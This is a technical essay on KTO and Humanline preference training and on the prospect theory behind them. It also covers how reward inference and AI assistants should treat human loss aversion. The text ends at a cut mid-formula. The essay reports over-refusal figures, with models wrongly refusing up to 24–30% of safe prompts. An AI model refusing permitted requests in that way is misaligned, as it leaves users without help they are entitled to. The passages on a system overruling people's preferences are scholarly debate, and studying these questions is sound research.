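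On the three preference datasets, the 4-to-3 balance in favor of good examples worked best "regardless of which group was in the minority". The best weights therefore depended on how many good and bad examples there were. If the weights had reflected a fixed human dislike of bad answers, they would have favored bad examples even after correcting for those counts. However, the counts don't explain why 4 to 3 beat an equal balance.

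BCO goes further and weights bad examples by prompt, so that a model with mostly bad ratings for coding does not learn to avoid anything that looks like code. It estimates the probability that a bad example's prompt comes from the thumbs-up data, then divides that by the probability that it comes from the thumbs-down data to get the example's weight. A bad example whose prompt has a 20% chance of coming from the thumbs-up data gets a weight of 0.25, and one with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4.

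Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, connect KTO to classification from another direction. They trained small classifiers to recognize good answers from the internal activations of a language model. They used cross-entropy for the training, but also worked out what KTO would look like for such a classifier. If p is the probability it gives to "good" and the reference model always gives 0.5, then

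$$
r_\theta - z_0 = (1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}
$$

Cross-entropy uses the same log odds without the factor 1 − p. Girrbach and colleagues describe KTO as a prospect-theoretic version of logistic regression, with loss aversion in its two weights. But they note that cross-entropy can have the same asymmetry if a developer adds class weights.

They attribute the factor 1 − p to human-inspired caution about confident predictions, saying that it reduces updates when p is near 0 or 1, but the factor shrinks only near 1. The expression also peaks at about 0.28 when p is 0.78 and falls back to zero as p approaches 1, so a classifier that literally maximized KTO's value would stop at 78% confidence in an answer that everyone had rated good. KTO avoids this only because it treats z₀ as fixed during each update, a choice made for stability.

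### Repairing the reference point

The reference point can also make training less stable. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) used KTO to reduce toxic replies in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning, divergence from the reference model spiked and the model learned less from bad examples.

KTO's gradient suggests how a spike could reinforce itself. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference point rises from 0 to 20 nats. For a good output at 20 nats, the gradient factor grows from 0.0105 to 0.025. For a bad output at −20, the factor shrinks from 0.0105 to 0.0018. As the model drifts, KTO therefore pushes harder on good outputs that are already far above their original probability and largely stops correcting bad ones.

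Lim and colleagues proposed a variant called KTO-S, which changes the sign of the reference point when the implied reward is positive. For a good output, the value becomes

$$
\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta + S z_0)\big), \qquad S = \text{sign}(r_\theta)
$$

A higher z₀ now moves every output farther from the steep part of the curve, so drift weakens all updates. But the boundary between gains and losses moves from z₀ to zero, and the value jumps there, which doesn't happen in prospect theory's value function. With z₀ at 20 and λ_D at 1, the value is 0.12 for a reward just below zero and 0.88 for one just above.

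Lim and colleagues report steadier training with KTO-S than with KTO, but the finished models were not clearly better. After supervised fine-tuning, 8.7% of replies to unsafe prompts were toxic with KTO and 8.5% with KTO-S, while wrongful refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. KTO-S shows that a method can give up the psychological meaning of the reference point and still reduce toxicity.

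### What each explanation predicts

If KTO is essentially a classifier, it should struggle when good and bad examples come from different kinds of prompt. Prospect theory gives no reason to expect this. Jung and colleagues took most of their good examples from one task and most of their bad examples from another. When a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of answer, the lowest overlap they highlight, KTO made the model worse than supervised fine-tuning did on the task that supplied most of the bad examples. BCO with its prompt weights still improved the model. This supports the classification account, but the account is incomplete because it doesn't predict that standard KTO would beat its logarithmic variant.

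The account based on unreliable labels does predict that. It also implies that KTO's advantage should grow as more labels are wrong and disappear when they are all correct. KTO had no significant advantage in Li's comparison on math problems, which fits this prediction, although the learning rate may have hurt its performance. Randomly flipping a known share of labels in one dataset would be a much better test.

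KTO may sometimes succeed simply because it can use more data. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, DPO could train only on unsafe prompts, because only those had both a good and a bad reply. KTO could also learn from good replies to safe prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO wrongly refused 1.0% of safe prompts, while DPO refused 24.0%. When the researchers restricted KTO to the unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on safe prompts rose to 30.6%, slightly worse than DPO's. KTO's advantage in this experiment came from the additional examples and had little to do with the shape of its curve.

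If the psychological account is right, KTO should look better to people than automated tests suggest. KTO's lead over DPO was indeed 5.6 points larger with human judges than with GPT-4, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 5.5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO's larger lead with human judges can be explained by a theorem about what preferences leave out. If everyone's reward for every answer to a prompt rises by the same amount, their choices between answers stay the same. But if the reference point stays fixed, the value of each answer changes. DPO can't capture this change because it learns from choices. KTO can't capture it either, because both sets of rewards lead to the same optimal model under the theorem, and KTO calculates its implied rewards from the model alone. If the reference point is the average reward for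 the prompt, it also rises by the same amount and the change in value disappears.

KTO's largest gain over DPO, on the GSM8K math problems, also fits poorly with the psychological account. People's feelings about gains and losses did not directly affect the test or the training ratings. A language model produced those ratings, though it may have learned human habits of judgment from its own training data.

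### Can both explanations be true?

A defender of KTO can reply that a curve may fit human judgment and also be good for training, possibly for the same reason. Limiting the influence of any one extreme value makes sense both for a person judging uncertain outcomes and for a method that trains on uncertain labels. The argument about noise also depends on a fact about people, since Ethayarajh and colleagues cite psychological research on unstable preferences to explain why feedback is unreliable.

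Even without prospect theory, a developer who knew that raters make mistakes would have a reason to choose a bounded, symmetric training loss, and could count the good and bad examples to decide roughly how to weight them. To test whether the psychology adds anything, researchers could train models on human ratings and on ratings from a program that makes random errors at the same rate. If KTO's value function captures how people judge text, its advantage over other bounded losses should be larger with the human ratings.

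## Is the later claim about perceived probability better supported?

KTO left out prospect theory's probability weighting. Liu and colleagues later based a method, Humanline, on it. Humanline does not rely on loss aversion, and in their KTO experiments they weighted good examples slightly more than bad ones (1.1 to 1). They argue that training works best when its data match people's impression of what a model might produce. Their experiments are good evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence for the psychological explanation.

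### How people distort stated chances

People tend to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Liu and colleagues use the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992:

$$
\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}
$$

Here, a is a probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion, with no distortion at γ = 1. The median γ among the 25 students was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5%.

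The formula applies to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or at least as badly in the case of a loss. An outcome's weight is the difference between two such figures. Suppose a gamble offers a 20% chance of winning $100, a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The 1992 medians give these weights:

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of an outcome at least this extreme | Distorted chance | Weight |
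|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Win $50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Lose $100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The best and worst outcomes count for more than their probabilities, and the moderate one counts for much less.

### From perceived probability to clipping

Online training, in which a model learns from its own fresh outputs, usually gives better results than offline training on a fixed dataset, often written by other models. Liu and colleagues explain this by supposing that people's impression of a model loosely follows what it produces, so fresh outputs come fairly close to that impression. Good outputs tend to have implied rewards that are too low when they come from a weaker model and too high when they come from a stronger one.

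They prove that a set of training outputs gives nearly the right value for human utility if its distribution is close enough to the perceived one. The proof does not show that fresh outputs come closest, because nobody has measured the perceived distribution. The proof also treats the weights as probabilities, which must add up to 1, but the weights in the gamble above add up to less than 0.9. Rescaling them would fix this.

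If the perceived distribution is what matters, developers could imitate it with data from any source. Liu and colleagues do this with rejection sampling, which discards some draws at random so that the rest follow a chosen distribution. For a long output with a tiny probability p, they simplify the weight to p^γ, which lets them treat each token separately. If r is a token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model, and M is an upper limit on that ratio, the token survives with probability

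$$
\left(\frac{r}{M}\right)^{\gamma}
$$

A token with half the maximum ratio survives 50% of the time when γ is 1 and about 66% when γ is 0.61.

This simplification assumes that more extreme outputs have almost no probability in total, which may be true for the very best answers but cannot be true for ordinary ones. If better answers hold half of the probability, the full formula gives a good answer a weight of about half its probability, while the simplified formula gives it a weight far greater than its probability. For an answer of 100 tokens, each with a 50% probability, p^0.61 is about 550 billion times p. Tversky and Kahneman described their formula as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the probability of any long answer is far below that range.

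The link to PPO and GRPO comes from a more general procedure that Liu and colleagues call humanline sampling. It rejects tokens whose ratio is too low or too high, using random cutoffs drawn from Beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1. PPO and GRPO instead clip the ratio to a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The theorem is that this clipping is a special case of humanline sampling. In the proof, both parameters of each Beta distribution grow without limit while its average stays the same, so the random cutoff approaches a fixed value.

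The proof is sound, but prospect theory does not allow those parameter values. In the version that Liu and colleagues derive from human weighting, the first parameter, γ, is at most 1 and the second is exactly 1. With the 1992 median γ for gains, the cutoff has a standard deviation of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with zero in the limit that produces clipping. Clipping and human probability weighting therefore belong to the same broad family, but the theorem does not show that clipping reproduces the human bias.

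In one respect, clipping does the opposite of prospect theory, which gives extreme outcomes extra weight. In Humanline, as in KTO, the outcome is the implied reward, and clipping removes the influence of the tokens with the most extreme ratios.

### Two changes to training

In practice, Humanline makes two changes to an existing method such as DPO, KTO or GRPO:

1. **Syncing.** Every k steps, the training program copies the current model into the reference model just before updating the current model. With k = 1, the reference model is always one update behind. Liu and colleagues compare this to people's standards changing as a model improves.
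2. **Clipping.** The program limits every token's probability ratio to between about 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the training loss. A token outside that range has no effect on the update. PPO and GRPO also calculate an unclipped term, so some tokens outside their range still affect the model.

The clipping limits are asymmetric around a ratio of 1, but their logarithms are symmetric, at −1.5 and 1.5. Liu and colleagues chose the limits that worked best in experiments rather than calculating them from a human γ. Four other ranges scored within 2.3 points of the chosen one, with standard errors of about 1.3 points, so the exact limits seem to matter little.

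The main experiment trained Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for answer length.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
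| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Online training did 1.3 to 1.6 times as well as offline training, but offline training with Humanline matched it for all three methods. With GRPO, the Humanline version reached the online result in less than a sixth of the time, though it took about twice as long as ordinary offline training.

Humanline's success looks less complete without the correction for length. Uncorrected, it closed about 89% of the gap for GRPO and 59% for DPO, but only 11% for KTO, whose answers had become much shorter. KTO does not always fall short, though. When the offline data came from a different model, KTO with Humanline scored 20.3% without the correction, slightly above online KTO's 19.5%.

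Humanline's results also depend on the training data. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Humanline scored 67.5% with answers from a smaller Gemma model, compared with 66.5% for online training, but only 56.3% with answers from Llama 3. Results were also worse when the reference model assigned the answers' tokens a low average probability before training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to more frequent clipping, which leaves less to learn from each example.

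The mathematics experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, rewarded mostly for correct answers. The usual version of GRPO sampled new solutions at every step. Sampling 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps kept the total amount of data the same but made the model significantly worse. With Humanline, the model recovered within 1,000 steps, and both it and the model trained on new solutions at every step eventually solved about 59% of the test problems. Generation and training then no longer have to wait for each other, though how much time this would save in a large system remains an open question.

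### What the ablations isolate

Most of the improvement on instruction following came from syncing rather than clipping, which is the part that Liu and colleagues derive from probability weighting. Without syncing, the model did about as badly as with ordinary offline training. Clipping was also necessary, because syncing alone was still worse than online training.

Syncing can help for reasons unrelated to people's standards. KTO's curve flattens, so at β = 0.25, the value used in these experiments, a good output 20 nats above the reference point has only about 3% of the maximum influence on training. Copying the current model into the reference model moves the implied reward back toward zero, so the example regains influence. DPO's loss flattens similarly once the preferred output is far ahead of the rejected one.

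The drawback is that the reference model no longer keeps the trained model close to where it began. Syncing at every step worked for instruction following, but on mathematics the rewards collapsed, and the sync interval k had to be between 12 and 24 steps. A theory of how people judge outputs does not predict this difference between the tasks. Liu and colleagues link the collapse to the smaller model.

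They also compared their syncing with an earlier method that copies the model after an update instead of before it. The earlier method did much worse, but it synced only every 1,024 steps. Because both the order and the frequency differed, the comparison does not show which one mattered.

Fixed clipping did at least as well as random cutoffs and was more stable, even though random cutoffs are closer to the human model. A more direct test of the psychology would keep the random cutoffs and compare γ = 0.61 with γ = 1, which removes the human distortion. If the explanation is right, γ = 0.61 should work better.

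The results for online training are a partial test of this claim. If fresh outputs show what a model really produces but people perceive something different, adding the distortion should improve online training too. The distortion raised scores by 0.3 points for KTO, 1.9 for DPO and 1.1 for GRPO. These gains are in the predicted direction, but they are small given standard errors of about 1.3 points for similar models. Liu and colleagues expected a smaller benefit here because fresh outputs are already close to what people perceive.

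PPO's developers introduced clipping to keep training stable, and engineers still justify it that way. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh said that GLM-5, a coding model from China, used a combination of online training and Humanline. But the model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), explains its asymmetric clipping as a way to keep training stable when the data come from slightly older versions of the model. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates computers. Its developers limit how far training can lower the probability of a below-average attempt, because updates based on old data go wrong fastest in that direction.

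Liu and colleagues present their perceptual explanation as complementary to those from reinforcement learning theory. Under those, online training may work better because its data cover more of what the model can do, because it trains the model to produce good answers and not only recognize them, or because it simplifies the search for a good model. These explanations could hold alongside the perceptual one, but they already predict that fresh data should help, so the advantage of online training does not specifically support the perceptual explanation.

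### Do people perceive a model's outputs this way?

The 1992 estimates of γ come from monetary gambles with stated odds. Liu and colleagues assume that the same distortion applies to text, though they acknowledge "no guarantee" of this. They accept the assumption because their main aim is to improve training and measuring people's biases over so many possible outputs is impractical. Their experiments did not test the assumption, since a reward model scored the training answers for instruction following and GPT-4.1 judged the results.

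The success on mathematics is even harder to attribute to human perception, because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the model reasons in language, which is a human abstraction. That would apply to almost anything a language model does, so it does not help identify where the method should fail. Training stability fits the result more easily, since clipping and syncing can steady training on any subject.

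Another problem with the assumption is that users judge a language model from one answer after another, not from stated odds. People who learn odds from experience often behave as if rare events were less likely than they are. Psychologists call the difference between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds the description-experience gap.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), analyzed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. In the experiments on learning from experience, participants drew outcomes from two options, usually for as long as they liked, and then made one choice that counted. In an early study that the review describes, people chose between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. When they read the odds, 36% took the gamble, but 88% took it when they learned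 about the options by drawing from them. The 20% chance of getting nothing seems to have mattered less to the people who drew.

Across the studies, the gap was about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured it. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and much smaller when both were risky. The gap arose mainly because people drew too few outcomes. They drew a median of 20 times across both options, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one of the possible results. Someone who draws ten times from an option will miss an outcome with a 10% chance about 35% of the time, so a person who has read ten answers from a chatbot could easily have missed a fault that affects one in ten.

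Small samples do not fully explain the gap, because some of it remained when people had seen outcomes about as often as the stated odds implied. But the evidence on how people weight the frequencies they have seen is mixed. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found people gave rare events too little weight and 14 that found they gave them too much. In a review of the research, Erev describes a clearer pattern in which people are too sensitive to rare outcomes when they first read about them, and feedback then reverses the bias.

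For Humanline, what matters is how people's impressions differ from what the model really produces, so errors from small samples count too. Someone who reads news reports about a chatbot's worst answers may overestimate how common they are, as Humanline assumes. Someone who mainly uses the chatbot may underestimate how common they are, which would put that person's γ above 1. At a γ of 1.3, a 1% chance would count as only about 0.25%. Liu and colleagues' derivation requires a γ of at most 1, so it does not cover such a person.

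## When would a wrong model of human choice damage training?

A mistake in the theory behind a formula does little harm if the formula trains good models. Liu and colleagues took Humanline's formula from psychology but chose its clipping limits by experiment, so the method would work just as well if Tversky and Kahneman had misjudged how people perceive probability. The same is true of KTO, whose default weights leave out loss aversion.

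Mistakes in the psychology matter much more when developers use it to model the people whose choices are the training data. A system that infers what people want from their choices needs some account of how wants lead to choices, and if that account is wrong, the system misreads the choices. Developers can also use psychology to specify what outcomes are worth to people. A system built on the claim that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains will give up a $200 gain to avoid a $100 loss, whether or not the person it serves would.

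Suppose a KTO developer sets the weight on bad answers to 2.25 because users supposedly feel bad answers that much more strongly than good ones. The weight then becomes a claim about what answers are worth. Training with that weight lowers the probability of an answer that 60% of raters like, whereas training with a weight of 1.31 raises it. Both numbers are published estimates of λ, so the choice between them would affect which answers users see.

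### One refusal, two conclusions

Suppose a person refuses an even bet to win $180 or lose $100. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting, so that the value function is linear on each side of zero. Write w for what the loss is really worth to this person. It could be more than $100 if, say, losing the money would also mean paying a penalty on late rent. The person refuses when

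$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\times 180 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{180}{\lambda}
$$

A system that assumes λ = 2.25 predicts a refusal whenever w, the value the person places on avoiding the $100 loss, is above $80. It already assumed that w is $100, so it learns nothing new from the refusal. A system that assumes λ = 1.31 predicts that the person will take the bet, so to explain the refusal, it has to infer that w is at least $137.

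Suppose either system can pay $120 on the person's behalf to prevent a sure loss of the same kind. λ cancels out of the comparison because the fee and the loss are both losses. The system that assumes 2.25 keeps the money, and the one that assumes 1.31 pays. If the person has a λ of 2.25 and the loss is worth only $100 to them, paying wastes $20. If they have a λ of 1.31 and the loss is worth $150, refusing to pay costs them $30.

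Real systems usually allow for some randomness in choices, as the Bradley-Terry model does, so a single refusal wouldn't be conclusive. But more choices of the same kind don't help, because every choice about a mixed gamble with this loss depends on λ and w only through their product. For a person with a λ of 2.25 and a w of $100, that product is 225. Given enough of their choices, a system with λ fixed at 1.31 will estimate w as 225/1.31, or about $172. This estimate will predict their bets perfectly but still be wrong about what they want. Only a different kind of question can expose the mistake, such as whether the person would pay $120 to prevent the loss.

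Both systems could also be wrong about why the person refused. If Gal is right about inertia, the refusal may be weak evidence about the loss, whatever the value of λ. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a related error, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper picks the flashier of two packages because they can't judge the cheaper one on its merits, a robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Some of these errors do much less damage than others, so developers may be able to favor the less harmful ones.

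### How accurate does the model have to be?

Researchers can't easily check whether they have inferred a real person's goal correctly, because they would have to infer the true goal from behavior too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people and chose their goals for them. They gave the simulated people different biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion, and measured how well a robot could infer the goals from their behavior.

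When the robot treated a biased person as a noisy version of a rational one, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior. Approximate models often did much better, and in many cases it was enough to assume the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. This is encouraging for developers who know that people are loss-averse but not how strongly, though less so if a refusal is really caused by inertia, because then loss aversion is the wrong type of bias.

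Chan and colleagues also found that some biases make people's preferences easier to infer. In a simulated driving task, the robot had to identify which of four sets of preferences a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if speed mattered enough to them and merged otherwise, which roughly halved the number of possibilities. In the simplest environments, loss aversion was the only bias that never made preferences easier to infer than rational behavior did, at any strength. The case for modeling it therefore depends on avoiding errors. However, the simulated value function also flattened for large gains and losses, so the result does not isolate the effect of λ.

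Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, it is always possible for someone to behave almost exactly as the model predicts and for the system still to get their goals badly wrong. However, that person would have to deviate from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

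Their second result rules out these contrived cases by assuming that choices respond smoothly and consistently to what people want. If θ* stands for the numbers that describe a person's true goals and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behavior} \,\|\, \text{assumed behavior})\big]
$$

The constant c is larger when choices depend more sharply on goals. Halving the divergence between real and predicted behavior halves the limit on the squared error. Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred goals in grid-based tasks and a spacecraft-landing game.

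This guarantee is useful only if the model is already close, and published values of λ can differ widely. If a value difference of $10 changes the log odds of accepting the $180 bet by 1, and w is $100, then a λ of 2.25 predicts that the person refuses about 90% of the time, while a λ of 1.31 predicts about 8%. These predictions diverge by about 2 nats, whereas predictions of 90% and 85% would diverge by only about 0.01.

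### Robots that expect people to be cautious

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested prospect theory as a model of people who share a task with a robot. In a survey, they asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Stopping would make them late and incur a fine, and running a red light would cost $500. Most people said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and driving on was the better choice on average. The prospect theory model matched these answers better than a noisy-rational model did, with a log divergence of −5.7 compared with −3.3 (lower is better). When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the better choice, and the two models matched the answers about equally well.

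In the other task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower, and ten people who worked with the real robot built it in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it kept reaching for the cup its partner wanted. People finished sooner with the robot based on prospect theory, and its arm traveled a shorter distance.

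This is good evidence that a robot should expect caution, but almost no evidence about loss aversion. Every outcome in the driving task was a loss or zero, so changing λ has the same effect as changing how random the choices are. Every outcome in the cup task was a gain or zero, so λ has no effect. The gap between the options was also only one point, which mild, ordinary risk aversion would be enough to close.

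The robot succeeded because Kwon and colleagues fitted the model's settings to people's choices. Had they used the 1992 medians, the robot would have made the same mistake as its rival. With an exponent of 0.88 and a decision weight of 0.26 for the 20% chance of success, the unstable tower is worth as much as a sure

$$
\big(0.26 \times 105^{0.88}\big)^{1/0.88} \approx 23
$$

points, which is more than 20. Tversky and Kahneman's students overweighted small chances of a large gain, but most of the people stacking cups did not behave that way. They learned the odds by watching videos or building towers, which may be why.

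A model fitted to people's choices can also overfit, a risk Kwon and colleagues acknowledge for a robot with too little data. In the online cup survey, they scored each model on the same choices they had used to fit it, which favors the model with more adjustable settings.

### Learning λ along with the goals

More recent work estimates people's attitudes to risk and their goals together. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users chose between actions with uncertain results, and the robot had to learn from these choices how much each user cared about five things, including progress, clearance and collisions. Some users maximized expected utility, some followed the 1992 medians with λ = 2.25, and some had stronger biases with λ = 3.

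A learner that estimated the prospect theory settings as well as the goals chose much better actions for the two kinds of biased user. The learner that assumed expected utility still had a higher error as it received more comparisons, as the betting example predicts. For users who did maximize expected utility, the simpler learner was better, because the extra settings made learning less efficient. Assuming a bias that people do not have is therefore also an error, though a flexible learner can partly recover from it. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people. The biased users in their simulation followed the theory exactly, while real users may be cautious for reasons that none of the settings describe.

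*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) aims to reproduce differences between people. The study trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer as personas with different attitudes to gains and losses. It then estimated prospect theory settings, including λ, from the models' choices to check whether those settings differed between personas as expected. Because λ is a target here, an error in it would directly affect the advice a user receives.

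Sometimes the rater is a language model, as in the UltraFeedback data used to test KTO. A λ of 2.25 would probably be too high for these raters. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports λ estimates between 0.88 and 1.59 from models' choices about money, with no consistent loss aversion. A developer who corrected such ratings for human loss aversion could introduce a bias where there had been little or none.

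The robot-control method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* combines two of the uses of psychology. It learns from labels that mark stretches of behavior as safe or unsafe and from choices between pairs of stretches. Its safety component follows KTO, and the paper describes the weights on safe and unsafe examples as reflecting loss aversion. But the method calculates those weights from the number of examples of each kind and a setting developers can tune. The paper also shows that the safety component works like a classifier. The component would therefore not need to change if people turned out not to be loss-averse.

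The part that learns from pairs does depend on an assumption about people, namely that they prefer the behavior with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best available actions. If raters judge by results instead, the robot will learn the wrong preferences from their choices. In a test with human feedback on simulated driving, evaluators judged 85% of the method's behavior safe, compared with 77% and 63% for two alternatives. The test compared whole methods, so it does not show whether the assumption about regret is right.

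Researchers can also try to change how raters choose. In experiments reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), teaching people about a particular model of preference moved their choices toward it. This could make ratings easier to interpret, but teaching raters to weigh gains and losses equally would mean deciding in advance that loss aversion is a mistake.

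### Serve the weighting or correct it?

Suppose a system has correctly measured a person's λ as 2.25 and can accept or refuse bets for them. Should the system refuse the $180 bet, as the person would, or accept it because it gains $40 on average?

One argument for refusing is that the money and the feelings both belong to the person. If a loss would bother them more than an equal gain would please them, that is a real downside, and an assistant that ignores it is serving someone else's priorities. The person may also have good reasons they have not stated, such as the late rent.

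The argument for accepting is that people may be wrong about how a loss will feel. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* reports two studies in which people expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains, but the losses hurt less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away. Merkle (2019), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, followed investors from 2008 to 2010 and found a λ of about 2.2 for expected returns but about 1.2 for experienced returns. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion in their choices.

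These findings weaken the case for copying people's choices but do not settle it. Several rely on people's ratings of their own feelings, which are open to Kahneman's objection about rating scales. People may also care about losing money for reasons other than how it feels afterward. Merkle attributes at least part of the effect to faulty predictions but still calls loss aversion a legitimate part of people's preferences.

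Some researchers have chosen correction. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed removing loss aversion and probability weighting from people's answers before using them to recommend decisions. Suppose a patient would accept a treatment for a bad knee only if it had at least a 90% chance of a full cure and at most a 10% chance of death. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, expected utility theory puts life with the bad knee at 0.9. But if the patient counts death as a loss from their present state and a cure as a gain, the value u satisfies

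$$
0.9\,(1-u) = \lambda \times 0.1\,u, \qquad u = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\lambda}
$$

This leaves out probability weighting. u falls to 0.80 with λ at 2.25 and to 0.87 with λ at 1.31. A lower u makes the bad knee look worse and treatment more worthwhile. The correction therefore needs an accurate λ as much as a system that serves the patient's loss aversion would.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) correct for bias in human judgments when training language models. A language model estimates how likely it is that a bias influenced each judgment, and training gives less weight to judgments that are more likely to be biased. In their main test, three-quarters of the simulated labels favored a biased answer. The model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after ordinary training on these labels, and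 67.6% after training with the correction.

Those test questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. For example, it is a mistake to think that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Refusing the $180 bet isn't a mistake in that sense. The correction also failed where the judge could not recognize the bias, with an improvement of at most one percentage point for the four types of bias that it detected with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues list loss aversion among the influences that can distort ratings, and they acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a model overrules what people say they prefer. That risk is greater for loss aversion than for errors of logic, because there is no agreed answer to check against.

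A system can sometimes act without settling whether loss aversion is a bias or a genuine preference. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, studied German workers, many of whom retire at exactly the official "normal" age, apparently because working longer feels like a loss of leisure. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year benefits workers in either case. If loss aversion is a bias, the change corrects their tendency to retire too early. If it is a genuine preference, their retirement compares more favorably with the new norm. By contrast, a large bonus for working longer makes sense if workers are biased but does harm if their preference is genuine.

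The bet can be divided in the same way. A system that acts on the person's λ of 2.25 and one that corrects it to 1 both refuse if the prize for risking $100 is less than $100, and both accept if it is more than $225. They disagree only about prizes between those amounts, where a system could ask the person.

Whether it asks about each bet or the whole series will matter. Someone who refuses the $180 bet 100 times gives up an average gain of $4,000, while taking all 100 bets would have carried about a 0.2% chance of losing money overall. A person with a λ of 2.25 should eagerly accept the whole series if it is offered at once. Even a system designed to serve a person's loss aversion must therefore apply it either to each bet or to the total, and λ does not determine which.

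### What one fixed λ does to different people

In the betting example, a system that sees enough choices between mixed gambles infers a loss equal to the true loss multiplied by the person's λ and divided by the assumed λ. The table applies this formula to three people for whom a $100 loss is worth exactly $100.

| Person's λ | Inferred loss if the system assumes 1 | Assumes 1.31 | Assumes 2.25 |
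|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $80 | $61 | $36 |
| 1.31 | $131 | $100 | $58 |
| 2.25 | $225 | $172 | $100 |

Even with the correct average, the system would still overprotect some people and neglect others. These errors could also differ between social groups. Chapman and colleagues found students more loss-averse than US adults in general, so a system with one λ for everybody would tend to conclude that the same losses matter more to students than to other adults, and might spend more to protect students.

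People seem to vary just as much in physical tasks. In a pilot study by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, people reached for targets while attached to a robot that would either help or disturb them, with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Their responses to the uncertainty differed greatly from person to person.

Estimating a separate λ for each person would help, but the estimate might not carry over to other decisions, since λ can change with the size of the stakes and the other bets on offer. Estimating λ also takes the right questions, such as the adaptive ones Chapman and colleagues used. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer involves no stated gamble, so a developer with only those ratings has no comparable way to measure a user's λ.

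## What does a method's success show about the theory behind it?

For centuries many people believed that malaria came from bad air rising off marshes, so they drained marshes to prevent the disease. Draining often worked because it removed the standing water where malarial mosquitoes breed. That success did not make the bad-air theory true, and people had no reason to stop draining when scientists gave up the theory.

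A method can work for a reason its inventors did not give. So with KTO too, the method's success does not by itself show that the psychology behind it is right, and doubts about loss aversion are not by themselves a reason to doubt the method. Both inferences are reasonable under certain conditions, though.

### When success is evidence

A method's success supports a theory to the extent that the method would probably have failed if the theory were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If T means that the theory is true and S that the method succeeds, then

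$$
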